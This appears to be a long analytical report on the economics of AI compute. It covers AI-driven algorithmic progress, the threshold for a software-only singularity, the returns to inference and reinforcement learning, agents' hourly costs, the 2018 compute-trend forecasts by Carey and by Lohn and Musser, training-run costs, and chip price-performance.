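Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. With the growth rates above, 1.34 a year for compute and 1.27 for algorithms, doubling the sum requires algorithms to improve at 3.9 a year, again about three times the earlier rate.

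Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra takes algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. With the larger labour share of 0.67, tripling the speed would take about five times as much. Because easy ideas run out sooner when discovery is faster, Cotra puts the current labour multiple at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

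Keeping up this pace is much harder than reaching it. A one-time tenfold boost to effective labour speeds up progress only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find. Under the formula for g_A, a lasting threefold increase in the growth rate of algorithms would require effective labour to grow roughly 200-fold a year, through AI researchers becoming better or more numerous.

### Could software alone be enough?

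Better algorithms could themselves supply the extra labour. Suppose AI does all the research, and its effective labour grows in proportion to A. With experimental compute held constant, the research equation becomes

g_A ∝ A^(w·λ − β)

If w·λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, so progress accelerates without new hardware. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. If w·λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises.

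With Whitfill and colleagues' values, w·λ/β is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. If experiments didn't need compute, w would be 1 and the ratio 0.95, just below the threshold. The values of w and λ/β are too uncertain to establish whether progress would slow down, and both describe a company whose researchers were human. Better software could also reduce the compute that experiments need.

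Whitfill and colleagues exclude this scenario by assuming, in their main model, that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They say that the forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins. METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption look doubtful. But Anthropic's researchers still need compute to test their ideas, so the findings don't show that hardware has stopped mattering.

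### Extrapolating by date or by compute

Many forecasters extend the horizon's growth by release date rather than by compute, because release dates are known while compute is often estimated, and because a trend over time includes every input that has been growing. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fits METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

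Forecasts by date are sensitive to the period used to estimate the trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this much too low. The long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra had raised it only a little to allow for faster recent growth. Extending GPT-5's horizon at the faster rate since 2023 would have given about 26 hours for November, which is still short of a working week but much closer to it than the 10 hours from the original trend.

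While compute grows steadily, a forecast based on the long-run ratio of horizon growth to compute growth matches one based on the long-run trend by date, and both missed the acceleration. The recent trend by date did better because it captured other inputs that had sped up. Its success therefore doesn't make the date a better explanation than compute.

The two methods give different forecasts when budgets change. Extending a trend by date gives the same forecast whether OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its old rate after 2028 or stops growing. The compute model gives a different forecast for each case, though its accuracy depends on how much of the progress since 2023 came from inputs other than compute.

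## Compute spent each time a model is used

The time-horizon forecasts count the compute that goes into training and research. A finished model also needs compute for every task it performs, which researchers call inference compute. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference again on every task. Spending over a model's life is therefore

S = S_train + V·c/q

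where V is the number of tasks, c is the compute used per task and q is, as before, the compute a dollar buys.

Suppose training costs $100 million and the model performs a billion tasks at 10 cents each. If usage doubles, the training cost per task falls from 10 cents to 5 cents, while inference still costs 10 cents per task. If usage stays at a billion tasks but each takes 30 times as much compute, the inference bill rises from $100 million to $3 billion.

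A 30-fold increase in the compute spent per use is realistic. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares one such model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with its likely predecessor. The new training slightly improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long.

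### Returns to longer reasoning

When OpenAI launched o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute rose 100-fold, and the points lie close to a straight line because the compute axis is logarithmic. On that line, each gain of ten percentage points multiplies the compute needed by 2.15 (100^(1/6) = 2.15). If an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy, it costs $2.15 at 30%, $46 at 70% and $100 at 80%. The first ten-point gain adds $1.15 and the last adds $54, although both span the same distance on the chart's compute axis.

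In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that readers easily misjudge charts that plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially to produce constant gains, but readers are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential progress.

As with Elo ratings, the form of the law depends on the unit used to measure performance. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% raises the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. A 16-fold gain from 100 times the compute is a power law in odds with an exponent of 0.6. Odds may be the better unit where reliability matters, because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45% (METR, 2026).

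Simply trying again produces a similar curve. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, whose success rate rose from almost zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Simple probability can explain this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which stays near zero until n approaches 1/p and then climbs towards 1. Now suppose that as many tasks need 10 to 100 attempts as need 100 to 1,000, and so on. Every tenfold increase in attempts then solves about the same number of additional tasks, which is a logarithmic law. It helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer. In research that METR quotes, common ways of choosing among answers without an automatic check stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

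MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the performance gains from longer reasoning level off beyond some number of tokens, for models from every release period it covers. That number has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Similarly, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes newer models' gains mainly to a wider range of tasks and better reliability, rather than to efficiency.

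### Reinforcement learning compared with inference

OpenAI's launch material for o1 also charted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning. Multiplying that compute by 100 raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the inference chart. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain. Multiplying training compute by 10 therefore helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by 3 (√10 ≈ 3.2), and multiplying it by 10,000 helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by 100. The odds of a correct answer grow as roughly the 0.3 power of training compute, compared with the 0.6 power of inference compute.

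A later OpenAI chart covers a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, from early o1 to o3. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, so the odds of a correct answer grow roughly as compute to the power 0.33. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as expected if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI has not said how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so that comparison is a weaker check.

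Reinforcement learning can still be the cheaper choice, because the developer pays for it only once. Let R be the amount already spent on it and I the inference bill over the model's life. Multiplying reinforcement learning by m costs an extra (m − 1)·R. The same gain through inference costs an extra (√m − 1)·I. Since m − 1 = (√m − 1)·(√m + 1), reinforcement learning is cheaper when

I > (√m + 1)·R

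For a tenfold increase, the inference bill must be more than 4.2 times what the developer has already spent on reinforcement learning.

Early reasoning models met this condition easily. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pre-training, the initial training on text, and a tenfold increase raised that to 10%. But a chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord therefore expected cheap gains to end after perhaps one or two more jumps. Under the inequality, these gains last longer for a developer with more users.

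The estimate for a whole generation of models is much less favourable. Ord estimates that using 100 times the pre-training compute, roughly the step from one GPT model to the next, improves performance as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore as much as a million times the reinforcement learning compute. MIRI's figures support the inference estimate. Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times the inference compute, so replacing a 100-fold increase takes about 630 times.

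Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence for Ord's ratio thin. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI has not disclosed, and they may not be typical of reinforcement learning. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one. An improvement that large would close the entire gap with inference. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget.

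Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference doesn't apply to those tasks. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that they often require long outputs, which makes them expensive to run.

### The cost of an hour of work

We would expect agents to cost more per task as they take on longer tasks, since people also charge more for longer jobs. Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost is rising faster than the length. He divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a human. The growth rate of this hourly cost is the growth rate of the cost per task minus that of the horizon, so if both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same.

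METR runs its tests until performance levels off, sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending doesn't show what a given horizon costs. Ord uses a METR chart from August 2025 that plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task, with spending on the horizontal axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant cost per hour of horizon appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines further to the left mean lower hourly costs. The leftmost such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra 1% of spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. Ord places the saturation point where an extra 1% of spending lengthens the horizon by only 0.1%. There, a horizon 1% longer costs 10% more per task and about 9% more per hour.

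At the sweet spot, hourly costs range from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs are higher near the longest tasks the models can manage, sometimes above the human rate. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore costs about 25 times as much, which means that task length grows only as the 0.3 power of cost.

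These prices are for attempts that succeed only half the time. METR describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a failure, GPT-5's $240 per attempt becomes $480 per completed task. But agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so retrying may not complete a task even at that cost.

Ord finds that models with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. The evidence is weak, as Ord partly acknowledges. It covers few models, and Ord did not plot the costs against release dates. The true costs of o3 and GPT-5 may also be several times lower than METR's estimates, which were based on the costs of o1, an expensive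 model.

The method may also overstate costs, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks by the length of a shorter task. The budget in METR's chart applies to every task, including tasks longer than the horizon, and successes on those help raise the horizon.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may use more compute. The task may be larger, or the agent may use more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomical. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrates this with invented data. Ord replied in a comment that the early part of the curves is even better than Redwood assumed, with some horizons growing as the fifth power of compute or faster. This supports treating the cheap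 part of each curve separately from the expensive part.

Where performance has no natural end point, agents and people can be compared by how much they improve it on the same budget. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only the price of tokens would have left out most of the cost.

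### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Ord's comparison uses models that were among the best when they came out, and their prices at the time. Epoch AI objects that the same performance soon becomes much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell per year, using the number of tokens each model needed and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The table shows the results for the models that offered the best performance for their price.

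| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is consistent with no fall in costs. For GPQA-Diamond, the paper's method splits the 5.3-fold fall into factors of about 1.4 from cheaper hardware, 3.2 from better algorithms and 1.2 from stronger competition. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

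Token prices alone can mislead, because the number of tokens needed for a task changes too. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly 4-fold a year. Epoch AI found that scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold in those eight months, equivalent to 5-fold a year.

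Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. This can happen even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. If a fixed score becomes five times cheaper in a year and the new record score costs three times as much as the previous year's record did, then the new record costs 15 times as much as the old one at current prices. On GPQA-Diamond, holding cost constant roughly halved the rate at which scores improved among the models with the best performance for their price.

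How long a capability stays more expensive than human labour depends on the logarithm of the initial cost gap. In December 2024, o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per task, while a person could do one for $3. Ord (2025) assumed that costs would fall 4-fold a year and estimated that this 1,000-fold gap would take about five years to close. The benchmark's organisers later raised their cost estimate for a cheaper version of o3 tenfold, and Ord presumed that the same applied to the expensive one. That would make the gap 10,000-fold, which would take 6.6 years to close at Ord's rate, or four to six years if costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

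Epoch AI cautions that these declines may slow. Very small models may never be able to do some tasks, and models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### Budgets when the number of tasks grows

Cheaper tasks don't necessarily mean smaller bills. Leaving training aside, S = V·c/q, so spending on inference grows at the rate

g_S = g_V + g_c − g_q

Suppose a company starts with a million tasks a year at $1 each. Every year, better methods cut the compute per task to 28% of what it was, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute. The cost per task therefore falls to 0.28/1.4, or 20%, of the previous year's cost. The number of tasks grows 8-fold a year.

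| Year | Tasks (millions) | Cost per task | Total spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8 | $0.20 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 64 | $0.04 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 512 | $0.008 | 4.1 |

Each task becomes 125 times cheaper, and spending quadruples. Total compute grows 8 × 0.28 = 2.24-fold a year, faster than the 1.4-fold gain in price-performance. If lower prices cause all the growth in volume, the elasticity of demand is ln 8/ln 5, or about 1.3, so a 1% fall in price leads to about 1.3% more tasks. Spending rises as prices fall whenever elasticity is above 1.

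In this example, the tasks stay the same. If the company also moved each year to tasks that need ten times as much compute, the cost per task would double and total spending would grow 16-fold a year.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). That is the cost of five hours' work by the engineer in Ord's comparison. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Another year at that pace would bring it to $2.5 million per researcher per day. By contrast, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

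## The 2018 compute trend and forecasts of when money would run out

The use of chips can't grow so much faster than their supply for long. In 2018, researchers began asking how soon a lack of money would stop a similar trend in the compute used to train the largest AI models.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The original wording, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months, or 10.8-fold a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold in the five years between AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

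OpenAI measured training runs in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations from a model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of about a third. For AlexNet, the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

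Growth was similarly fast even without AlphaGo Zero. Google's 2016 translation system used 79 petaflop/s-days, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet, which also works out to a doubling every three and a half months. But the trend started from very little compute, as AlexNet trained for less than a week on two gaming graphics chips. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and a smaller part to better chips.

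OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest training runs had cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

### Carey's calculation

In July 2018, Carey worked out when the trend would become too expensive for companies and for the US government.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Carey used two historical rates for the fall in prices, tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century and tenfold every 12 years more recently.

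Carey used a starting cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and the experiments that led up to it, based on two rough estimates. The first was $10–30 million, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reportedly used hardware worth up to $35 million, partly for other projects. For the second, Carey took the $35 million that the final run would have cost at Google's public rental prices and guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that. This gave about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million including experiments.

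Carey set the private limit at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The government limit was $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

Carey made a small arithmetic error. Compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1/0.97 = 1.03 tenfold steps a year. The yearly fall in prices should be subtracted from 1.03, but Carey subtracted it from 0.97. Because the two numbers are so close, the error adds only a few months. The table gives the results in years, with and without the error.

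| | Carey, prices fall tenfold in 12 years | Carey, in 4 years | Corrected, in 12 years | Corrected, in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for cost to rise tenfold | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Time from $10 million to $20 billion | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Time from $10 million to $200 billion | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Extra time if new hardware cuts prices 1,000-fold | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

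Carey rounded the private limit to 3.5–4.5 years and the government limit to 5–6. Adding the longest delay from new hardware to the longest government figure gives about 10 years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for five years on existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

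### Lohn and Musser's version

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise, assuming that compute doubled every 3.4 months and prices stayed constant. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 if the chips always ran at full speed. They multiplied this by the compute the trend implied for the largest model at each date.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparison |
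|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US economic output | – |

The forecast assumes constant prices partly because cloud prices for graphics chips had not fallen for years. Falling prices would have delayed the point when money runs out by less than a year, because the trend doubles compute every 3.4 months, so each doubling of compute per dollar adds only 3.4 months.

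Chips would have run out sooner than money. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and lasted three years. By the end of 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would have needed every one of them for three years. If the true number of chips were ten times as large, this would have happened only a year later.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months to break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3, released in 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with the roughly 20,000 that the trend implied for the largest model at that time. GPT-3 used about 630,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had seven and a half years earlier, which is a doubling every 4.7 months, although Lohn and Musser described the 3.4-month doubling as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

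### A projection with slower growth

Epoch AI redid Carey's calculation in 2022 with a larger set of models. Training compute for these models had doubled about every six months since 2010, so it grew by a factor of 4 a year instead of 11.

| Time for prices to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised hardware | Years the trend could last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0 | 8 |
| 7 years | 3 | 12 |
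| 4 years | 6 | 18 |

In all three results, spending can rise roughly 14,000-fold, close to the 20,000-fold rise from Carey's starting cost to the government limit. The slower growth therefore explains most of the extra time. It also increases the effect of falling prices. Without specialised hardware, switching from the slowest price decline to the fastest adds about one year in Carey's calculation and nearly four in Epoch AI's.

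Epoch AI gave the 8-year case a weight of 75% and simulated 10,000 paths in which growth gradually returns to the pace of Moore's law. The median path reached 10^25.9 operations, or about 8 × 10^25, in 2025.

### What happened to training compute

The rapid growth was ending around the time OpenAI described it. Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release, and found that growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). This estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, which used most of their compute to simulate games. With them included, growth slowed more sharply, to 3.3-fold a year. After comparing several ways of choosing models, Epoch AI concluded that 4- to 5-fold a year best summarized growth up to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for the largest language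 models at 5-fold a year since 2020.

The next table compares well-known runs with AlphaGo Zero, assuming a 3.5-month doubling for the trend.

| Model | Released | Predicted multiple of AlphaGo Zero's compute | Estimated actual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 460 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 390,000 | 130 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 100 million | 3,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.6 billion | 5,800 |

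Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, was the largest training run known to Epoch AI until GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, puts Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

Growth in the last two rows averages only 2.8- and 2.6-fold a year because it is measured from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than was typical at the time. GPT-3, two and a half years later, used only twice as much compute. Measured from GPT-3, growth averages 4.2-fold a year to Grok 4 and 3.6-fold to Astra.

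It is hard to tell whether that last figure reflects a real slowdown. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may be missing. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of 3 either way, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Errors of that size hardly affect the comparison with OpenAI's trend, which Astra missed by a factor of about 270,000.

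Epoch AI's 2022 projection came much closer, but it was too low. Grok 4 used about six times the compute projected for 2025, well above the top of the uncertainty range, 1.4 × 10^26. Part of the error came from a low starting level, since fourfold yearly growth from GPT-3 would have given about 3.6 × 10^26 by July 2025. Astra is nearer the projected path, which reaches roughly 3 × 10^26 in 2026 and 10^27 in 2027.

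### What the largest runs cost

The cost of a training run depends on how the developer accounts for the chips, which remain useful afterwards. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) charge each run only for the value its hardware loses during training. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips offer more compute per dollar. A hundred-day run on new chips therefore costs about 9% of their purchase price, plus electricity.

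This method puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Across 41 of the largest models, the cost per run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high but grow at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. Someone has to finance that purchase, so it may be the better figure to compare with a spending limit. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the hardware purchase reaches the limit 3.4 years sooner than the cost of the run does. At the growth rates Carey assumed, it would reach the limit less than two years sooner.

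The final run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues assume that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff's pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost.

Later estimates continue the upward trend:

- GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, according to Epoch AI. The middle of each range gives a cost of roughly $400 million.
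- Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Epoch AI reached this figure both from rental prices and from depreciation plus power, but both methods rely on the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which comes from vague public statements.
- GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $920 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, and less if its newer chips were cheaper to use.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost per run grew 2.9-fold a year. That is between the annual growth rates given by Cottier and colleagues (2.4-fold) and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (3.5-fold). Cottier and colleagues projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Their trend gives about $860 million for September 2026, close to the rough figure for Astra.

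Forecasts from inside the industry were much higher. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training runs costing close to $1 billion were already under way. ITPro reports that he expected costs to reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". No run with a public estimate has come near $10 billion, but the costs of some recent models from Anthropic and others are unknown.

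### Compute growth, prices and willingness to spend

Carey's largest error was in the growth of compute. If compute had kept growing tenfold every 0.97 years, a run in July 2025 would have cost at least $3 trillion, even with the faster fall in prices. Grok 4 cost less than a six-thousandth of that. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it broke while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, before the calculation appeared. Lohn and Musser cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, about what AlphaGo Zero's final run had cost.

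Money therefore did not run out in 2018, and it is uncertain what slowed growth. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 operations they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

Carey's range for prices, a tenfold improvement every 4 to 12 years, holds up well, although the comparison rests on a guess about Google's internal costs. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, a dollar bought about 5 × 10^16 operations. For Grok 4, a dollar bought 10^18, about 19 times as many, or a tenfold improvement every six years. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost the full $10 million, the improvement was tenfold every 4.3 years.

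Lohn and Musser's assumption that compute prices would stay constant was too pessimistic. Grok 4's training got about five times as much compute per dollar as their figure of $450 per petaflop/s-day implies, even though that figure assumed chips running at full speed. But when compute doubles every 3.4 months, getting five times as much per dollar delays the point when money runs out by only eight months. The growth rate they took from OpenAI, which they themselves doubted, mattered far more to their forecast.

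Carey's $20 billion limit was a large technology company's research budget for a whole year, and Lohn and Musser used national output as an absolute ceiling, so neither limit was a forecast of actual spending. Spending on a single run stayed far lower, partly because developers had other uses for their compute. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of research computing costs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Amodei's forecast was probably wrong because he expected developers to spend far more on single runs.

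Epoch AI's 2022 projection got the growth of compute about right, but its spending limit is still untested because its shortest scenario ends in 2030. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, the cost per run would reach Carey's limits of $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in spring 2030 if it grows 3.5-fold a year. If it grows 2.4-fold a year, it would reach them in autumn 2029 and mid-2032.

Training time may become a limit before money does. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. The largest runs would reach that length around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep up the same growth, and would reach the spending limits sooner.

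## What a dollar of AI chips buys

How soon spending reaches those limits depends partly on how fast compute gets cheaper. From 2023 to 2025, buyers of AI chips got much more performance for each dollar, but in 2026 the price of renting a given chip rose sharply.

### The record since 1900

The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew a well-known graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. The post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends the graph to 2023 and argues that the doubling time has been shrinking, to about 11 months by then. If it kept shrinking, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2023, compared with about 10 times under the usual estimate of a doubling every two to three years. According to the post, the doubling time shrinks because each computing technology improves slowly,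 then quickly, then slowly again before another replaces it. A trend fitted only to graphics chips would miss the next replacement.

One sceptical commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years after that. Progress was therefore slowing, with yearly gains of about 115%, 67% and 52%. Another objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and the post's author replied that chips can also get cheaper without getting faster.

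Data since then support the sceptics. If compute per dollar had doubled every 11 months, a dollar would have bought about eight times as much compute at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. By Epoch AI's measure, it bought 2.5 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the post uses the best-value chip on sale and Epoch AI averages over the chips people bought.

### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

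The 49% yearly gain used in the budget examples comes from an estimate that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

q = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The average gives more weight to chips that buyers spend more on. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The average was only 2.3 times the H100's, because most of the money went to Nvidia's chips.

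Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Switching to less precise arithmetic therefore doesn't count as progress, although a developer whose models can use 8-bit numbers does get twice as many operations.

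Purchase prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip's card or module, but not the server, the building or the electricity. The estimate uses a single price for most chips, so it misses later discounts. It also counts chips when they are sold, which may be months before they run, and leaves out chips from several makers, such as Cerebras and Groq.

Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI calculates that it is 37 times as cost-effective, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

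### Improvement in jumps

The next table gives averages calculated from Epoch AI's sales figures. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
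| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

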